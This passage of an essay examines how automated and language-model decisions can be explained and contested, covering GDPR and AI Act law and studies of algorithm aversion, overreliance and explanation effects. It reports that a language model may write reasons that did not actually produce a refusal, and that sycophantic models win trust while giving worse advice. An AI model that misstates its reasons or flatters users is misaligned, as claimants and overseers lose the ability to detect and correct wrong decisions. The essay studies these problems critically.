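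Some counterfactuals are almost enough on their own to justify challenging a decision. For example, a job applicant has grounds to demand a review if he learns that the employer's software would have offered him an interview had he been white. Huang and Grote think this holds even if race wasn't the main reason for his rejection. Behm would have needed to show more than that a better test score would have got him an interview. He would also have had to show that his illness lowered his score without affecting how well he could do the job.

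Other counterfactuals are useful only to someone with the right knowledge. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates at high risk of chronic fatigue. The model would have rated him at low risk if he weren't vegan, presumably because vegan diets often contain little iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron, so the usual pattern probably doesn't apply to him. The counterfactual gives him a good argument against the prediction, but only if he knows these facts about iron.

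Counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in the data. A woman who reads that she would have qualified if she had $4,000 less may realize that the agency has counted her mother's money. But she may instead receive an equally true statement about her income or the size of her household, which might not reveal the error. Huang and Grote recommend showing people their records and asking whether the records are correct.

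Every refusal has many true counterfactuals, and an institution that wants to avoid complaints can choose a harmless one. Checking them all quickly becomes impractical. Software might reject a Black woman when it would also have rejected her as a white woman or a Black man, but not as a white man. Finding this requires changing race and sex together. With n characteristics that shouldn't matter, and one alternative for each, there are 2ⁿ − 1 sets of changes to test, which is 7 for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

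Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people test their own suspicions by running a limited number of altered applications, with a caseworker to help choose them. The cap is necessary because unlimited queries could reveal private data or let someone copy the model. Even then, a counterfactual is weak evidence against the rule itself. If a $10,000 savings limit is unfair to people saving for a funeral, telling an applicant that they would have qualified with $4,000 less confirms only that the agency applied its limit.

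### What the law requires

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), software alone may make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person only if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. In cases of contract or consent, the organization must at least let the person express their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. If a law authorizes the decision, that law must include suitable safeguards.

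The GDPR also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* notes that lawyers disagreed about whether the regulation gave people a right to an explanation. The phrase "an explanation of the decision" appears only in the regulation's preamble, which isn't binding by itself.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, largely settled this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her credit as too poor, but the information the credit agency later gave her suggested that her credit was very good. The court held that she had a right to a concise, understandable explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Sending her a complex formula or a description of every step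 would not be enough.

According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. A company cannot always escape these duties by having someone else make the final decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

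Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of an AI system's output. According to RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, the organization that used the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, and if the system is on the Act's Annex III list of high-risk uses. The list includes many decisions about jobs, education, credit and public benefits. Article 86 excludes the listed systems for critical infrastructure. A system that recommends hip surgery would normally count as high-risk because it is a medical device, a category separate from Annex III, so Article 86 wouldn't cover it.

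AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program, points out that Article 86 applies only where the GDPR doesn't already give the person a right to an explanation. Article 86 doesn't itself create a right to appeal. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organization BEUC, argues that the explanations must still be good enough for people to challenge decisions effectively.

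It is less clear whether Article 86 already applies. Under the Act's original timetable, it would have applied from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, took effect on 27 July and postponed the duties for Annex III systems until 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). But the European Commission's *Article 86* page lists the article under remedies, in a different chapter from the main duties for high-risk systems. A claimant could therefore argue that the right has applied since August. A company could answer that a right tied to high-risk systems makes little sense before the rules for those systems apply.

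American credit law has a simpler requirement. As Vredenburgh notes, lenders must give the "principal reasons" for refusing someone, whether a person or a program made the decision. Under Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules, a lender can't just tell an applicant that she failed to reach the qualifying score. But the official commentary allows the lender to name a factor, such as length of residence, without explaining how it counted against her. She also has no general right to have a person reconsider the decision, so she may get an explanation without a chance to contest the refusal.

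### When the decider is a language model

Suppose the benefits agency has a language model decide claims and write the letters. The reasons in a letter may not be the ones that produced the refusal, as the experiments with hints showed. The Austrian customer could see that something was wrong because the information she received didn't fit the refusal. A language model's letter will nearly always fit the refusal, so the claimant would have no such clue.

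For the savings limit, the agency can divide the work as the bank could, using the model only to read the bank statements and the published rule to decide. But the agency may also help people above the limit who are in "exceptional hardship", and deciding what is exceptional takes judgment. Vredenburgh would rule out an opaque system for an important entitlement like this one if it kept people from understanding how to meet the rules.

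The agency could still truthfully describe the documents and instructions it gave the model, and test how changes to the claim affect the answer. Since a language model may answer differently each time, the agency would have to run each version of the claim repeatedly. If the model refused the claim in 18 of 20 runs when her debts were mentioned and in 17 of 20 when they weren't, the debts probably made little difference. The Austrian case concerned a credit score, so it doesn't settle whether such an account would describe the "principles actually applied" by a language model.

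Alternatively, an official could read the claim, decide whether the hardship is exceptional and give her own reasons. People's accounts of their motives are unreliable too, but Lazar replies that an institution can explain its decisions without them. It can show what procedure it followed, what evidence it used and whether it treated similar cases alike. This works only if the official makes the decision herself. If she writes reasons for whatever the model has chosen, she may justify the refusal without revealing that the model reacted to a foreign name.

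An audit could reveal such a pattern by changing the names on thousands of claims and comparing the results. That would give the public much of what Lazar thinks the agency owes them, but it would do little for an individual claimant. If an audit finds that 2% of refusals are wrong, a claimant who was refused still doesn't know whether hers is one of them.

A human official could settle that by deciding the claim afresh, provided they haven't seen the model's answer and have the power to overrule it. The model's actual reasons then no longer matter to the outcome, because the new decision rests on the official's reasons. The extra work may be modest. If the agency refuses 20,000 claims a year, one in five refused claimants asks for a fresh decision and each decision takes an hour, the agency needs 4,000 hours of work a year, or two to three full-time officials.

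However, many people with good grounds for a complaint won't ask, as Vredenburgh's point about Behm's father suggests. So the agency should also have officials decide a random sample of unchallenged refusals again from scratch. When they find a mistake, the agency should pay the claimant the rent support she missed, even though she never complained.

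## How people respond to decisions they cannot follow

Suppose a benefits agency uses software to decide claims, and four in five of the people it refuses never ask for a fresh decision. Some of them may trust the software, while others may distrust it but have no time to complain. The agency therefore cannot conclude from their silence that the public accepts the software, and neither attitude would show that the refusals were right.

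Studies of how people respond to AI systems they do not fully understand measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse. Willingness to accept a decision is whether people go along with it, or say they would. Trust is their belief that the system is reliable. Appropriate reliance means following the system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

Suppose a model advises surgeons whether to operate and is right in 80% of cases. Let r be the share of its right advice that a surgeon follows, and w the share of its wrong advice that she follows. She has only two options, so she decides correctly whenever she rejects wrong advice:

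share of advice accepted = 0.8r + 0.2w

share of correct decisions = 0.8r + 0.2(1 − w)

| Surgeon | r | w | Advice accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Follows four in five recommendations at random | 80% | 80% | 80% | 68% |
| Follows selectively | 95% | 20% | 80% | 92% |

The last two surgeons accept the model's advice equally often, but one does worse than she would have by always following it, and the other does much better. A study that recorded only how often surgeons agreed with the model would not show this difference.

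### Leaving an algorithm after seeing it err

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people act as admissions officers and predict how well real business students had done, using eight facts about each student. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts. Some participants first saw the results of 15 predictions by the model, by themselves or by both, and others saw none. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine a cash bonus of up to $10.

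In all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. These included two studies on air travel in which people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Across all five studies, 83% of the people who saw both the model's and the human results had seen the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to choose it. Seeing their own mistakes did not make people significantly less likely to bet on their own forecasts.

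Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable. In the largest study, which had 1,036 participants, people who had seen no results expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 American states exactly right by number of air passengers, but it ranked only six exactly right. They also expected to get about 17 exactly right themselves, while people actually got about two. Even among those who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 55% bet on it after seeing it perform, compared with 63% of those who hadn't seen it.

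The same team then looked for a way to make people more willing to use a model. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), 288 people predicted school students' scores on a mathematics test and learned that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to use its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

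A second study, with 816 people, allowed smaller adjustments. When people couldn't change the model's forecasts, 47% chose to use it, compared with 71% when they could move the forecasts by 10 or by 5 percentiles, and 68% when they could move them by only 2. An adjustment of 2 percentiles makes little difference to a forecast that is typically off by 17.5, and it gave people no new information about how the model worked. It still raised acceptance by about 20 percentage points. Using the model helped these people because it forecast better than they did, but the same small adjustment might also make people more willing to use a bad model.

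### Preferring an algorithm's advice

Other experiments seem to show the opposite attitude. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, showed them an estimate of 163 pounds and let them revise their guess. Some read that the estimate came from an algorithm, others that it came from people in an earlier study. The researchers then measured how far each person moved:

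weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Someone who first guessed 143 pounds, then changed to 153, would score 0.5. The average was 0.45 when people thought the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people. People also gave more weight to advice they thought came from an algorithm when they forecast the popularity of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and when they predicted whether one stranger would be attracted to another (0.38 against 0.26). When the team asked 119 academic researchers to predict the attraction result, they expected people to prefer human advice.

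Logg and colleagues also gave 403 new participants one of the air travel tasks from *Algorithm Aversion*. They randomly assigned some to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and others to choose between the algorithm's estimate and another participant's. Comparing these choices with those in the later experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues explains much of the apparent conflict.

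| Choice | What people knew about the algorithm's errors | Share choosing the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Another person's estimate or the algorithm's | Nothing | 88% |
| Their own estimate or the algorithm's | Nothing | 66% |
| Their own forecasts or a fixed model's | Its average error | 32% and 47% |
| Their own forecasts or those of a model they could adjust | Its average error | 68% to 76% |

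Only the first two rows are directly comparable, because the tasks differed. They show that some apparent dislike of algorithms is a high opinion of one's own judgment. This can't be the whole explanation, because in one of the 2015 studies people who had seen the model err also rejected it when the alternative was somebody else's forecasts. Whether people have seen the algorithm's results matters too. Nobody in the experiments on algorithm appreciation had watched the algorithm fail, and in the earlier studies people who had seen no results usually preferred the model or were indifferent.

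How researchers measure the response may also contribute. When they measure weight on advice, people can move their estimates partway toward the advice, while a bet requires them to choose one source and give up the other. Expertise also mattered. Seventy American national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and their forecasts with algorithmic advice were less accurate than those of ordinary participants.

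These experiments involved small amounts of real money, so they are better evidence of behavior than surveys are. But the participants who turned against the model had learned the right answers, and people affected by opaque decisions often never do. These people may therefore keep accepting a system's advice because they don't see its mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues expect people to be more willing to use algorithms whose errors they can't see.

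### What people want from an explanation

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies in which 2,475 people answered questions about AI systems for tasks such as reviewing parole, allocating vaccines and sorting photographs. In samples representative of the American and British public, people rated the importance of being able to understand such systems at about 3.7 out of 5, where 3 meant "moderately important". They gave higher ratings when the stakes were high or when the system distributed something scarce. Ratings did not differ significantly between systems that decided by themselves and systems that only advised a person.

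Participants leaned towards accuracy when the researchers made them weigh it against understanding. They moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one with the opposite qualities. In the larger, preregistered version, with 1,344 people, the average answer was about a quarter of a standard deviation to the accuracy side of the middle. People leaned further towards accuracy when the stakes were high, but the difference was tiny in the larger version.

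The slider's design favored this result, since a system that is "not at all accurate" is useless however well people understand it. All seven studies also used hypothetical cases. They show that people would give up only so much accuracy for understanding, but they don't show how much a patient would give up for an explanation of her own treatment. As Rudin argues, a readable model may not require her to give up any accuracy.

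*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision making* reports on citizens' juries, whose members seemed to value explanations less in health care than elsewhere, and less than professionals often assume. Jurors who favored explanations wanted people to be able to learn from a decision and improve their prospects, and wanted bias to be easier to find. The first reason applies to an applicant who hopes to qualify for a loan next year, but less to a patient with a broken hip, who mostly needs the right treatment.

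People may also demand more explanation from software because they think they already understand how a person would make the same decision. Romain Cadario, Chiara Longoni and Carey Morewedge tested this in *Understanding, Explaining, and Utilizing Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which includes five preregistered experiments with 2,699 people. Participants rated how well they understood the way a doctor or an algorithm identifies skin cancer, tried to explain it, and then rated their understanding again. Explaining lowered their ratings more for the doctor than for the algorithm, so they had overrated their understanding of the doctor's process more.

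People who felt they understood the doctor better than the algorithm were less willing to use the algorithm. A short description of how the algorithm worked made them more willing, and similar wording made Google advertisements for a skin cancer app more effective. The choices in the main experiments were hypothetical, but the advertisements reached real users. Neither the experiments nor the advertisements tested whether people who felt they understood the algorithm could tell when its diagnosis was wrong.

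### When explanations help people reject bad advice

Sarah Jabbour, David Fouhey and colleagues did test this with doctors and other hospital clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They gave 457 American clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure, including chest X-rays, and asked whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. The clinicians saw AI predictions, some from an ordinary model and others from one that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose heart failure in patients with a high body mass index. A randomly chosen half of the clinicians also saw image explanations, which highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction.

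| AI predictions shown | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no explanation | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The explanations for the biased model often highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, which could have warned the clinicians. Yet the explanations recovered only 2.3 percentage points of the lost accuracy (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so a moderate benefit is possible, but they did not undo the harm. No real patient depended on the answers. On a ward, clinicians might look more carefully at a highlighted X-ray, or they might have less time to do so.

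Explanations can also make people follow wrong advice more often. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), by Gagan Bansal, Tongshuang Wu and colleagues, people judged the tone of reviews and answered law school admission questions with help from an AI. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether or not the answers were correct.

A readable model doesn't reliably prevent this. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports preregistered experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. People who could see a simple model's workings were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake. The researchers suggest that the extra information overloaded them. Rudin's engineers had time to study their models and find errors in the data, whereas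 these participants had to judge one apartment after another.

Explanations help more when they make an answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people working on hard mazes followed wrong advice less often when the explanation made checking the route much easier than solving the maze themselves. A highlighted patch on an X-ray doesn't make checking easier in this way, because a clinician still has to work out whether the patch indicates heart failure. Showing the refused loan applicant the income figure the bank used is closer to the maze example, because she can compare the figure with her payslip.

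The timing of an AI's advice also affects how much people rely on it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs that made people think before relying on an AI, such as having them decide first or wait for its answer. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did. But the 199 participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most, so a company that chose its design by customer satisfaction would probably reject the most effective ones.

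### Fluent, hesitant and agreeable machines

A conversational model can produce an explanation for any answer, right or wrong. In a preregistered experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and colleagues found that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025). People relied less on incorrect answers when the model also provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. This fits the result with the mazes, because a source or a contradiction gives people something to check.

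A longer explanation can persuade people even if it gives them nothing more to check. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. People also tended to overestimate how often the models were right.

Expressions of doubt can reduce this effect. In an earlier preregistered experiment, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and other colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, most of whom had help from a simulated AI search engine. When its answers began with first-person doubt, people agreed with it less and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Outside an experiment, a model would need to express doubt mainly when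 it is likely to be wrong, because hedging at random would make people reject good advice as well as bad.

In nine studies reported in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human Versus AI-Generated Empathy* (2025), Matan Rubin and colleagues gave 6,282 participants supportive messages written by AI. Participants found the messages more empathic when they believed a person had written them. This suggests that people somewhat resist apparent empathy from a machine, although the studies measured how people felt about the messages and not whether they followed bad advice.

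People seem less resistant to a model that takes their side. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a model. Those who talked to a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted this model more and were more willing to use it again, although its advice was probably worse.

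Professional training only partly protects people from following wrong AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors who had taken a course on AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the doctors received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. They scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the doctors who received recommendations without errors. The trial was small, but its result agrees with the much larger study of chest X-rays.

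Members of the public can have the opposite problem and fail to benefit from good advice. In a preregistered randomized study, *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British people medical scenarios. Language models working directly from the scenarios named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used their ordinary sources. Some left out important details, and others didn't pick the right suggestion from those the model offered, so the failure lay partly in the conversation. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions.

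Law provides a clearer case of acceptance without understanding. *Objection Overruled!* (Eike Schneiders and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which a total of 288 lay people were asked about legal advice from lawyers and from a language model. When they didn't know the source, they were more willing to act on the model's advice than on the lawyers'. This concerns how convincing the advice was. Because participants had no legal training to check the advice and reported only what they would do, the finding doesn't show that the model's advice was better or that people with a real case would follow it.

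### Why acceptance is poor evidence

People do accept decisions they don't understand. Their acceptance also depends on things that have little to do with whether a decision is right, such as whether they can adjust a forecast by 2 percentiles, whether the word "algorithm" is used, and how long the explanation is. An institution could use all of these to reduce objections without correcting any mistakes.

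In a preregistered meta-analysis of 106 experiments, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, especially on tasks that involved making decisions. This suggests that people are often bad at telling when to follow a system, since otherwise the combination should usually do at least as well as the better of the two. Adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better, while adding the AI tended to help when people were better. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference. The average covers very different tasks and systems, so it does not justify removing the surgeon from a particular hospital, though it is a reason to test what she adds.

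A hospital can measure r and w separately by mixing wrong recommendations into practice cases with known answers. Ordinary use gives a poor estimate of w when the model is reliable. If the model is wrong in 1% of cases, a surgeon who sees 300 patients will get only about three wrong recommendations, and she may come to expect none.

The benefits agency can't run such a test on claimants, who usually can't tell a correct refusal from a wrong one. If complaints fell by half after the agency introduced a new language model, the model might be making fewer mistakes or writing more convincing letters. The agency could find out which only by deciding a sample of the refused claims again from scratch.
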